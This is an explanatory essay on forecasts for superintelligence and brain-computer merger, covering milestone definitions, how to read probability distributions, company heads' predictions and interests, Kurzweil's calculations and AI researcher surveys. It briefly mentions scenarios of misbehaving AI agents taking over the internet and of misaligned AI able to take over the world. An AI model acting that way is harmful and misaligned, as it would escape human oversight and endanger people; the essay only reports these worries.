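# When Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Merger Might Arrive: The Proposed Dates and the Evidence for Them

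## What is being dated, and how to read a dated forecast

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, but forecasters have predicted when it will arrive, some within only a year or two. A few people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have also speculated about when human brains might merge with computers. Books and interviews often present the two predictions together, but the evidence for them hardly overlaps, so someone could accept one date and reject the other without contradiction. Dates for superintelligence are based on AI systems already in wide use, which researchers test constantly, while dates for a merger have to be based on brain implants in a small number of patients.

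The early dates for superintelligence rest in large part on an argument by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he defined such a machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. His argument, reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, was that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a phrase that now covers any rapid growth in AI ability that results when AI improves AI and each improvement speeds the next. He thought it "more probable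 than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

### Milestones before superintelligence

A forecaster who believes in Good's loop has reason to care most about the moment when AI takes over AI research, since the rest might follow quickly. Many of the dates in circulation belong to that moment, or to some other point short of superintelligence. Roughly in order of difficulty, the usual ones are:

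| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Code so well that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Research so well that the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Match skilled humans across most cognitive work |
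| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone adopts it |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Far outdo the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The coder, the researcher and TED-AI are terms from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that builds a mathematical model of AI progress. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets a stricter test for each. An Automated Coder, if brought back to the present day and given 5% of an AI company's computing power, must keep work going as fast without human coders as it would go with human coders and no AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher must pass that test and, with a further 1% of the computing power, match a research staff in which everyone has the "research taste" of the best person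 there, meaning skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them. TED-AI, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, must be able to automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States, though not all at the same time.

For superintelligence the group needed some way to say "much better", and settled on a ratio. The gap between the AI and the best human must be twice the gap between the best human and the median professional:

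s(ASI) − s(best) = 2 × [s(best) − s(median)]

Here s is a skill level measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for how far someone is from the middle of a group. If the best person in a field is four standard deviations above the median, a superintelligence is twelve above it. No real population includes anyone at that level, so the group imagines drawing an unlimited number of people from parallel Earths and asking how rare the AI's level would be among them. This thought experiment makes the definition exact, but nobody could carry it out.

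AGI is the loosest term on the list. The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using it, except to refer vaguely to the whole set. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses it for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The forecasting website Metaculus has a four-part definition that includes robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice charity, criticises that definition as both too strict and too loose, because an AI could do most office work and fail it for lack of a good robot hand, or pass it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, which hikers can see clearly from the valley, but once they are in the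 mist they cannot agree on whether they have entered the cloud. Ord thinks we have reached the mist, and notes that a February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that the AI available then already qualified as AGI.

HLMI looks more precisely defined, but its place in the table is debatable. Read literally, "every task" includes plumbing and surgery, which TED-AI does not require, so HLMI could well come later. Small changes in wording also shift the forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues report that the AI researchers in one large survey gave a median date of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They explain that the later milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the AI Futures Project describes the same survey item as all occupations becoming "fully automatable", which requires only capability, and 80,000 Hours cannot see why occupations should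 take so much longer than tasks when an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Perhaps the respondents pictured a few jobs, such as the priesthood, that people would choose to keep, or perhaps they answered without much thought. A reader who saw 2047 in one article and 2116 in another would probably assume that the dates came from groups who disagreed, rather than from the same survey.

Individual forecasters also give different dates for different milestones. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the project's Eli Lifland had a median at the turn of 2026 of mid-2032 for the Automated Coder and January 2035 for TED-AI. By November 2026 the group's dates had moved much closer to the present but still differed by milestone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect the Superhuman AI Researcher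 to arrive during 2027, more likely than not, and give TED-AI only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Reporting the first of those forecasts as "superintelligence in 2027" would overstate it by two milestones.

Some dates refer to AI's effect on the world rather than to an ability. In November 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, gave about a 50% chance that "the point of no return" would come by 2030. Ord's own forecast is for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and would be powerful enough to take over the world if its aims were bad. An AI could pass every test in the table some time before either happened.

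### Four things people call a merger

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. To read, it uses electrodes to pick up the electrical activity of nerve cells and software to work out what the person is trying to do. To write, it stimulates the cells. "Merging with computers" can mean at least four uses of a BCI, and evidence for one can be nearly worthless as evidence for another.

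The most modest form of merger is a medical implant that reads brain signals. When a person with paralysis tries to move a hand, a cursor moves on a screen. Information flows from the brain to the computer, which responds much as it would to a mouse, so "merger" overstates the connection.

A consumer device for healthy people might use the same electrodes, but forecasting its date also means predicting what customers and regulators will accept. Healthy people would have to be willing to have brain surgery to move a cursor faster, and regulators would have to let a company offer it, unless a headset could read signals well enough to make surgery unnecessary.

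Building a fast two-way link is again an engineering problem. The device has to write to the brain as well as read from it, and its information rate (the useful information it carries, in bits per second) has to exceed what people already achieve by typing, talking and looking at a screen. That probably requires a much higher channel count, which is the number of separate points at which the device records from the brain or stimulates it.

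Thinking shared between brain and computer goes further still. Part of a person's train of thought would run in the machine, and they would no more notice consulting it than they notice consulting their own memory. This presumably requires a fast two-way link, but it is unknown whether such a link would be enough, because the brain may not be able to use data that arrives quickly. Merger in the strict sense requires both a fast, broad two-way link and thinking that brain and computer share as one system.

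"Merge" is also used much more loosely, so that heavy dependence on AI already counts. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026), a hostile account of the idea, collects Altman's remarks on what a merge could be. They range from people becoming "really close friends with a chatbot" to people uploading their brains to the cloud, which Altman called "the full-on-crazy version". Neither is a brain-computer interface, because the friendship needs no device in or on the head and the upload replaces the brain instead of connecting to it. A prediction that counts anything in this range as a merge cannot fail, since some people are already close friends with a chatbot.

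### A date as a spread of probability

A careful forecaster has a probability distribution for when superintelligence will arrive, with some chance assigned to each year and some left over for the far future and for never. A single date summarizes that distribution, and there are several ways to choose one. The mode is the most likely single year. The median is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates by which it reaches 10% and 90%, and the range between them is the 80% interval.

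For an event that could come soon but might run into unforeseen trouble, these summaries land far apart. Here is an invented forecast for an invented milestone:

| Period | Chance that it arrives then | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 12% | 17% |
| 2029 | 10% | 27% |
| 2030 | 8% | 35% |
| 2031 | 6% | 41% |
| 2032 | 5% | 46% |
| 2033 | 4% | 50% |
| 2034–2039 | 13% | 63% |
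| 2040–2059 | 27% | 90% |
| 2060 or later, or never | 10% | |

The mode, or most likely year, is 2028. The median is five years later, at the end of 2033, because the distribution is right-skewed, meaning that the chances rise steeply and then fall slowly. The 10th percentile is around the end of May 2028 and the 90th is the end of 2059. Although 2028 is the most likely year, there is an 83% chance that the event will not have happened by the end of it. The most likely period also depends on the length of the periods being compared. By decade, the 2030s are most likely, at 36%, against 27% for the rest of the 2020s. The forecast has no average date because it includes a chance that the event never happens, and "never" can't be averaged with dates.

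Real forecasts look much like this. At the end of 2025, Lifland's forecast for the Automated Coder had its 10th percentile in mid-2027, its median in mid-2032 and its 90th percentile in 2085, so the 10th percentile was five years before the median and the 90th was more than fifty years after it. Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution for TED-AI, as Ord describes it for Forethought, peaked in 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then, and had its median in 2030. Its 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord objects to summarizing this distribution as "four years", because readers would hear "three to five" and most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining".

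Newspapers made this mistake with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose the year in the title because it was their mode, and their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project published new medians around the start of 2026, and afterwards complained that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others had compared them with the old mode. It admitted that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently. Comparing 2027 with Kokotajlo's new median of December 2030 makes the forecast seem to have moved more than three years later. His median had moved from 2028, so the actual change was about a year smaller.

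Many forecasts also carry a condition that people often omit when repeating them. Lifland and colleagues expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance is 60% if nobody slows AI development down and 10% if somebody does, and that there is a 25% chance that governments or companies slow it. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%, which is slightly less likely than not. Other conditions are theories about AI. The same update cites a simple model by Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI takeoff, that puts superintelligence about a year away if AI can keep speeding up its own improvement through better software alone. A reader who doubts that AI can do this may accept the calculation but not expect superintelligence by that date.

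### Three questions for any evidence

Forecasts seldom rest on direct measurements of the thing they predict. The AI Futures Project's dates have relied heavily on tests by METR, a research organisation, of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and coding is a small part of "virtually all cognitive tasks". The AI Futures Project calls the step in its model from skill at AI research to general ability "very rough". A survey measures what people believe, and an implant trial may measure how fast a patient moves a cursor.

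A forecast can reach beyond what has been measured, both in time and in kind. For time, the AI Futures Project offers the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far, and says it would not dream of confidently extending its own main trend by thirty years. Differences in kind are harder to judge. Kokotajlo says he doesn't know whether full automation of coding requires AI that can handle month-long tasks or hundred-year ones, and no amount of data on hour-long tasks will settle that. The gap between moving a cursor with a brain-computer interface and sharing thoughts through one is larger still.

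A forecast that spreads its probability over many years is hard to prove wrong. If the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, that won't refute the invented forecaster above, who gave that outcome 83%, and testing the rest of the forecast would mean waiting until 2059. Stating the milestone exactly helps. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, restates a prediction by the AI company Anthropic precisely enough to come out true or false, then argues that it will probably come out false. Redwood also wishes Anthropic had made predictions about the years in between, which can show early that a forecast is wrong. This happened with the AI Futures Project's model in 2026. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November.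 In November, as Lifland and colleagues recount, the project worked out from a METR report on Anthropic that the factor was about 1.7. METR's estimate was loose, but the project concluded that its model had been wrong and brought its dates forward.

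## Dates given by inventors and company heads, and their reasons

Most of the dates that reach the public come from a few people who build AI or fund it. Besides Kurzweil and Altman, they include Elon Musk, whose companies make AI models, robots and brain implants; Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic; Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google's AI lab DeepMind; and Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Where a speaker gave a number of years, the last column counts them from the day he spoke.

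| Speaker | When he said it | What is to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2005, again in 2024 | AI reaches human level | 2029 |
| Kurzweil | 2024 | Tiny robots in the brain link it to the cloud | 2030s |
| Kurzweil | 2005, again in 2024 | The "Singularity" | 2045 |
| Musk | April 2024 | AI is smarter than any one human | End of 2025 |
| Musk | August 2026 | AI is superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 |
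| Musk | September 2026 | AI outdoes people in all fields | End of 2027 or 2028 |
| Altman | 2017 | Humans and machines merge (other people's guesses) | 2025–2075 |
| Altman | February 2026 | Early versions of superintelligence | About 2028 |
| Amodei | June 2026 | "Powerful AI" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Son | October 2024 | AI 10,000 times smarter than a person | 2035 |

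Kurzweil is the only person in the table who gives his own date for a merger. The range of 2025 to 2075 comes from Altman's *The Merge*, but he was reporting what other people in Silicon Valley guessed. Some of them were guessing when AI, or a genetically enhanced species, would surpass humans, rather than when a merger would happen. Altman himself thought the merge had begun a few years before he wrote, with phones and social media feeds, and would continue gradually.

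Altman's remark about superintelligence was also more tentative than its coverage suggests. The News International headlined its report *OpenAI Sam Altman predicts AI superintelligence by 2028* (2026), but in the speech, given in New Delhi, Altman said that on the current trajectory OpenAI "may be" a couple of years from "early versions" of superintelligence, and that he could be wrong. In September he told *TIME* that a year earlier he had not expected a short path to superintelligence but now thought it might happen. In his statement of 30 November, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) prints in full, he calls for limits on superintelligence but gives no date for it.

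Musk tends to push his dates back as they approach. In April 2024 he thought AI would exceed all humans combined in five years, by 2029. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* it would take roughly five more years, until about 2031, according to forum user SmokingJoe's (2026) summary of the recording in *Elon Musk on AI*. His one-year forecasts have also moved back, though their wording changed from "smarter than any one human" to superhuman ability at everything that "doesn't require shaping atoms". *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reports that by September he had dropped the exception for physical work and added a year. AzerNEWS's *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human capabilities* reports his late November prediction that superintelligence and robots will vastly outperform people in every field, but gives no date.

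Hassabis, by contrast, now expects AGI sooner than he did. In December 2025 he said it was five to ten years away, in May 2026 he said it would come around 2030 or a little sooner, and in October he said two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He changed his forecast partly because of progress in AI agents, which carry out many-step tasks without waiting for instructions. But in April he listed things that AI still lacked, including the ability to go on learning from experience, dependable memory and consistent reasoning, so his October forecast presumably depends on researchers supplying them within three years. He also sets a high bar for AGI. To pass his "Einstein Test", as Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes it, an AI that has learned only what people knew in 1911 must come up with general relativity.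 Most people could not do that, so his AGI may be closer to superintelligence than the name suggests.

Amodei's predicted dates have hardly changed. At Davos in January 2025, he expected AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks in two to three years, so by 2027 or early 2028. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if AI's scaling laws hold for another year or two. Scaling laws are regular relationships between the computing power that goes into a model and its performance. Amodei says that they have more than a decade of evidence behind them and that they predict general cognitive ability. But researchers originally measured how well a model predicts text, and the laws don't specify how good those predictions must be for a model to count as a genius. By September, Amodei had a second reason for his forecast. Amodei (2026),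 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. The essay gives only one near-term number, six to twelve months, for the danger of a swarm of misbehaving AI agents able to take over the whole internet.

### How Kurzweil gets to 2045

Of all these speakers, Kurzweil has published the most explicit calculation. He starts from the argument, made in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), that each generation of a technology supplies the tools for making the next, so progress accelerates. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a flat chip, follows an S-shaped curve and eventually reaches its limit, and then another method takes over. He counts five such methods in computing since the 1890 United States census, from electromechanical calculators to integrated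 circuits, and expects a sixth.

In his simplest model, V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys and W is the stock of knowledge about building computers. More knowledge gives proportionally better computers, and better computers add to knowledge proportionally faster:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dV/dt = abV

Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. Kurzweil adds that spending on computers is also growing exponentially, so knowledge accumulates faster still and its growth rate increases too. He mistakenly calls this double exponential growth. His formula for V has the form (B^(ct))^(dt), which equals B^(cdt²), and that grows faster than an exponential but far more slowly than a double exponential.

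The slip doesn't affect his dates, because he took them from a curve fitted to 49 real machines. Those machines doubled in speed per dollar every three years up to 1950, every two years up to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The fitted curve is a true double exponential:

calculations per second for $1,000 in year y = 10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11)

He then estimates the brain's computing speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The curve reaches that level late in 2023. It reaches the level of ten billion brains, his figure for the whole human race, in 2049.

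The 2045 date comes from a slightly different sum in his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page-by-page reconstruction, sets it out roughly like this:

1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second.
2. By 2030 the world will spend at least $10¹² a year on computing, enough for 10⁹ purchases of $1,000 each.
3. In the early 2030s $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second. Each year's new computers will then add 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶, about as much as all human brains.
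4. By the mid-2040s $1,000 will buy 10²⁶, and each year's new computers will add 10³⁵, a billion times as much as all human brains.
5. The change in step 3 is not yet profound enough to count as a singularity. The change in step 4 is.

The last step determines the date, but Kurzweil gives little reason for it. AI Impacts asks why a world that doubles its thinking capacity every year, as in step 3, would not already be in upheaval. If a thousandfold advantage were enough, the same calculation would give about 2036, and a millionfold advantage about 2041. AI Impacts also points out that he should count all the computers running, not just those made in a year, though this makes little difference if computers last only a few years.

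The estimate for the brain seems the least certain number, since nobody knows how much of what a neuron does counts as computation. But the fitted curve is so steep that even a very large error moves the date relatively little. If a brain needs a thousand times more computation than Kurzweil assumed, the curve reaches that level in 2032 instead of 2023, and if it needs a million times more, in 2040.

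The forecast therefore depends on computing per dollar growing as fast as Kurzweil expected, and it has grown more slowly. *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, says that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation. That is between 13 and 14 doublings in some eighteen years, or one every sixteen months. His 2001 curve implies a gain of about 220,000 times over the same period. The two figures may not be based on quite the same machines, but that difference alone could hardly explain a twentyfold shortfall. Computing kept getting cheaper exponentially, but without the acceleration described by his "law of accelerating returns".

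The sequel still says that "we have kept on schedule". The step from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ requires nine tenfold improvements in about thirteen years. At one doubling every sixteen months, they would take forty years, which moves the milestone from the mid-2040s to the early 2070s. More spending can't close the gap, since spending the world's entire annual output, more than $10¹⁴, on computers would supply only two of the nine. Better software might close it by getting more out of the same chips, but the date would then depend on progress in software, which the curve doesn't measure.

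### From equal computing power to equal intelligence

Kurzweil wrote in both 2001 and 2005 that brain-sized hardware is necessary but not sufficient for machine intelligence. A machine that performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second could use all of them to forecast the weather, and nobody would call it intelligent. He argued separately that people would get the software by copying it from the brain. His evidence was that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, databases of scans were doubling too, and working models of brain regions followed soon after the data. He concluded that engineers would understand the brain well enough by the end of the 2020s.

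As AI Impacts notes, this argument suggests that the software will come quickly, but it gives no estimate in years and no comparison with the timing of the hardware. The yearly doubling of data gives a date only if we also know how much data would be enough, and twice as many scans may not bring twice the understanding.

Today's leading AI systems came largely from training on huge amounts of text and other data, without anyone first decoding the brain. Kurzweil's 2001 essay did mention a similar approach, in which neural networks would learn to read and then work through the world's literature, but he thought copying the brain was "the most compelling scenario". His date for human-level AI may therefore turn out about right even though his main argument for it did not. His broader prediction that more computing power would bring more intelligence has been more accurate. Altman wrote in 2017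 that the most surprising thing he had learned at OpenAI was how closely AI breakthroughs tracked computing power.

A single number can't show when a machine equals a person. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, yet Tom's Guide had reported in October that AI still made basic errors of logic. Kurzweil's chart would have to represent both facts as a single point on a line.

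The calculation also counts only computers. It has no term for electrodes, surgery or the number of neurons that a device can reach, yet Kurzweil now uses its result as the date of a merger. In 2001 he described the Singularity as a period of technological change so fast that it would rupture human history. In the 2024 book he kept the same date but described the Singularity as the event in which people "merge with AI" through virtual neurons in the cloud. The size of the predicted effect has also changed. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical chapter on Kurzweil, quotes him as saying that by 2045 merging will multiply intelligence "a billion fold". Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news article, quotes a later interview in which he puts the increase at a million-fold.

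Kurzweil's plan for linking brains to computers relies on nanobots, robots the size of a blood cell or smaller, which would enter the brain through its capillaries. In 2001 he expected the technology to be viable by 2030. His evidence was that the key parts of machines were shrinking about 5.6-fold in length every decade. At that rate, parts would become about 175 times shorter over thirty years, but this doesn't show that they could be built into a robot that can reach a neuron and record its signals. Mediafax reports that he expects nanobots to make the link in the 2030s.

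### Merging to keep up with AI

Altman and Musk argue for a merger because they expect AI to outgrow unaided human intelligence and fear what will happen to the side that falls behind. Altman compares AI and humanity to two species that both want to be dominant. Since only one can be, he argues, they will come into conflict unless they become "one team". He calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario" and suggests that people may otherwise turn out to have been a "biological bootloader" for digital minds. A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one and then has nothing left to do.

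Musk puts more weight on speed. At a conference in Dubai in 2017, he said that people take in information quickly through their eyes but put it out very slowly, by typing with their thumbs on a phone, while computers exchange it far faster. He thought a high-bandwidth link to the brain might keep people useful and help them stay in control. Kurzweil had already conceded in 2001 that "unenhanced humans" would not keep up. More recently, Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* similarly says it is hard to see how people will keep their collective grasp on the world without new technologies beyond AGI, and predicts that these will include a faster fusion of humans and machines.

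This argument has some merit, because if AI does come to run most of what matters, people who can barely follow it will have little say. But a faster connection wouldn't give people and AI the same aims, and Altman's "one team" depends more on shared aims than on bandwidth. It is also unclear what the human half would contribute. If the machine thinks a thousand times faster, a person linked to it could see its conclusions but hardly keep up with it. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) presents Kurzweil's enthusiasm alongside a more basic worry from the philosopher Susan Schneider. She argues that after enough enhancement, the person who remains "may not even be you", in which case merging would not be a way for anyone to survive.

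Whether or not these objections hold, the argument is about why people should want a merger, and it gives no reason to expect one by any particular year. People have badly wanted a cure for dementia for a long time, and that has attracted money and talent, but nobody could have used it to predict when a cure would arrive. At most, the argument sets a deadline, because a merger meant to keep people level with AI has to happen before AI pulls far ahead.

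The dates in the table make that deadline hard to meet. If Musk is right about the end of 2027, the merger would have to happen within about a year. Kurzweil expects the full merger by 2045, but according to the publisher's description of his 2024 book, AI will vastly outstrip people during the 2030s, so people would spend years behind. The earlier superintelligence arrives, the less a merger can help people keep up. The way out would be for superintelligent AI to design the brain interface itself, but then people would depend on the goodwill of the AI they were hoping to match.

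In 2017, Altman proposed that people speed up to match the machines, but in 2026 he seems to favor limiting the machines instead. His November statement proposes limits on how smart superintelligence may get "relative to people". These limits could rise as safety measures improve and "as human capabilities grow".

### What the speakers know and what they stand to gain

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have all had access to AI systems months before the public, along with internal records of how fast those systems are improving, so some of their statements are good evidence. For example, Amodei's claim that progress sped up over the summer of 2026 describes something his company can measure and outsiders can later check. But his estimate of "a year or two longer" is an extrapolation like everyone else's, and his better data helps mainly with the first few months. Kurzweil's and Son's long-range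 dates are not based on unreleased models.

Against this stand their interests, which are large and mostly point the same way:

- Kurzweil works for Google, and in September 2026 he became a product and vision advisor to Subsense, a start-up that wants to put particles into the brain through the nose and use them as a brain-computer interface. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that the firm has raised $27 million, is experimenting on mice and is years from having a product. The company's own announcement, from Subsense (2026), promotes the appointment with his predictions of 2003 and 2014 about nanobots and a "synthetic neocortex in the cloud".
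- Altman runs OpenAI, which needs investors to pay for its data centres. He also co-founded Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company, and OpenAI invested in it in January 2026. He therefore has a stake in both forecasts.
- Musk founded the implant company Neuralink, sells AI models through SpaceX, and is developing humanoid robots at Tesla.
- Amodei's company now has a share price. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares had dipped below their offering price of $83 in late November, then rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading after Amodei published a new essay.
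- Hassabis is chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He also runs the drug-discovery firm Isomorphic Labs, which raised $2.1 billion in 2026, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026).
- Son's SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors.

Six early dates from these speakers are not six independent pieces of evidence, because most of the speakers watch the same trends and compete for the same capital, and saying "2060" would put them at a disadvantage. Their interest in an early date doesn't make their forecasts false. People who expect superintelligence soon have good reason to work on it and buy shares in it, so the belief could have come before the money. Hassabis has admitted to another motive, saying he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take AI seriously. That aim is respectable,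 but like a sales motive, it gives him a reason to sound urgent.

Actions that put these people at a disadvantage are better evidence of what they believe. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost". Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. A company that was only pretending to be near something dangerous would have little reason to stop work, though it might have some, since a warning also advertises the product, and Anthropic's shares went up on the day. On balance, the delays suggest that the two companies mean what they say about the next few models, though they could still be wrong about the date.

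The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI forecasts, thinks the press is far too easy on these speakers. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) argues that Musk postpones the date when a forecast fails, that his errors are nearly always in the direction that raises his share prices, and that reporters print the new date without checking the old one. Marcus adds that Altman was claiming PhD-level ability for GPT-5 thirteen months before he told *TIME* that superintelligence had only recently come into view.

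Marcus also gives reasons that don't depend on anyone's motives. AI systems still make things up. They have not written novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and he judged that they had met approximately none of the ten challenges he set at the end of 2024. AI has barely affected the economy, and he cites San Francisco Fed estimates of weak productivity growth. Against the claim that a billion humanoid robots will soon be several times more productive than people, he quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who calls it a "hallucination" and says that no robot in use is even 1% as productive as a human.

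These points weaken some forecasts more than others. The point about robots counts against Musk's forecast, which covers "all fields", but barely affects Amodei's, which is about geniuses in a data centre. Weak productivity shows that AI had not transformed the economy by the summer of 2026, but progress in the laboratory could still have been rapid, because companies take time to change how they work. Marcus suggested in early September that the most exceptional human work remained out of AI's reach, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later undermined that suggestion. His complaint about invented facts still holds, and a system that confidently makes things up is hard to describe as superhuman at "anything digital".

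Marcus has twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars on these forecasts, and says Musk never replied. A million dollars is so little to Musk that his silence is almost no evidence of how confident he is.

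## Surveys of AI researchers and panels of forecasters

Most AI researchers have less at stake in an early date than the heads of AI companies do, and when thousands of them are surveyed, their combined date for human-level AI is about twenty years later than the one company heads give. The best-known survey is one of 2,778 researchers that AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the first results. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a revised version in a journal in October 2025, two years after the survey.

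### Who answered, and what they read

AI Impacts collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and found working email addresses for about 18,500 of them. It offered each person $50 and said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, so that strong opinions about AI would not affect who took part. Even so, only 15% replied.

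That matters if the people who didn't reply think differently from those who did. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace describes how the team checked for such differences. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely than average to reply, and those who did expected HLMI about eleven years sooner than the other respondents, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. People who work on AI safety were probably more eager than most to reply, but only about a tenth of respondents called the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest.

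Respondents forecasting HLMI had to consider what "unaided machines" could do, ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and assume that science would continue without major disruption. Other respondents forecast the full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so neither milestone requires machines to be in economic use, although some respondents may have misread the second as requiring it.

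AI Impacts had asked researchers nearly identical questions twice before. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first round, in which respondents expected the full automation of labour to be 122 years away.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who took part | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
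| 10% chance of full automation of labour by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI hardly moved for six years. It then moved thirteen years earlier in about fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2023 survey covered more conferences than the 2022 one, but researchers from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as those from the added ones, so the earlier date reflects a real change in opinion.

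The 10% dates deserve more attention. In 2023, these researchers collectively estimated about a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every human task by 2027. The survey therefore supports the view that Musk and Amodei are probably wrong, but not that they are certainly wrong.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle includes the words "sooner than we thought", so the predicted dates seem to have moved earlier again.

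### From three answers to one date

Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve of probability over time to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves.

The curves are gamma distributions, which statisticians often use for waiting times because they start at zero and can rise quickly and then level off slowly. The chance that the milestone has arrived within t years is

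F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

Here k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over more or fewer years, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total chance 100%. For each person, a computer looks for the k and θ that minimize the squared differences in probability between the curve and the three answers.

Suppose there are only two respondents, Ana and Ben. Ana gives 5, 20 and 50 years for her 10%, 50% and 90% dates, and Ben gives 35, 80 and 160. A curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years closely fits Ana's answers, and one with k = 3 and θ = 30 years closely fits Ben's.

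| Years after the survey | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 3% | 27% |
| 40 | 81% | 15% | 48% |
| 60 | 93% | 32% | 63% |
| 80 | 98% | 50% | 74% |

The average reaches 50% after about 42 years, when Ana's curve is at 83% and Ben's is at 17%, so neither of them would have given the headline date. If Ben had answered "never", the average would have approached 50% without reaching it, however soon Ana expected HLMI. Some real respondents answered "never", and AI Impacts entered their answers as 100 million years.

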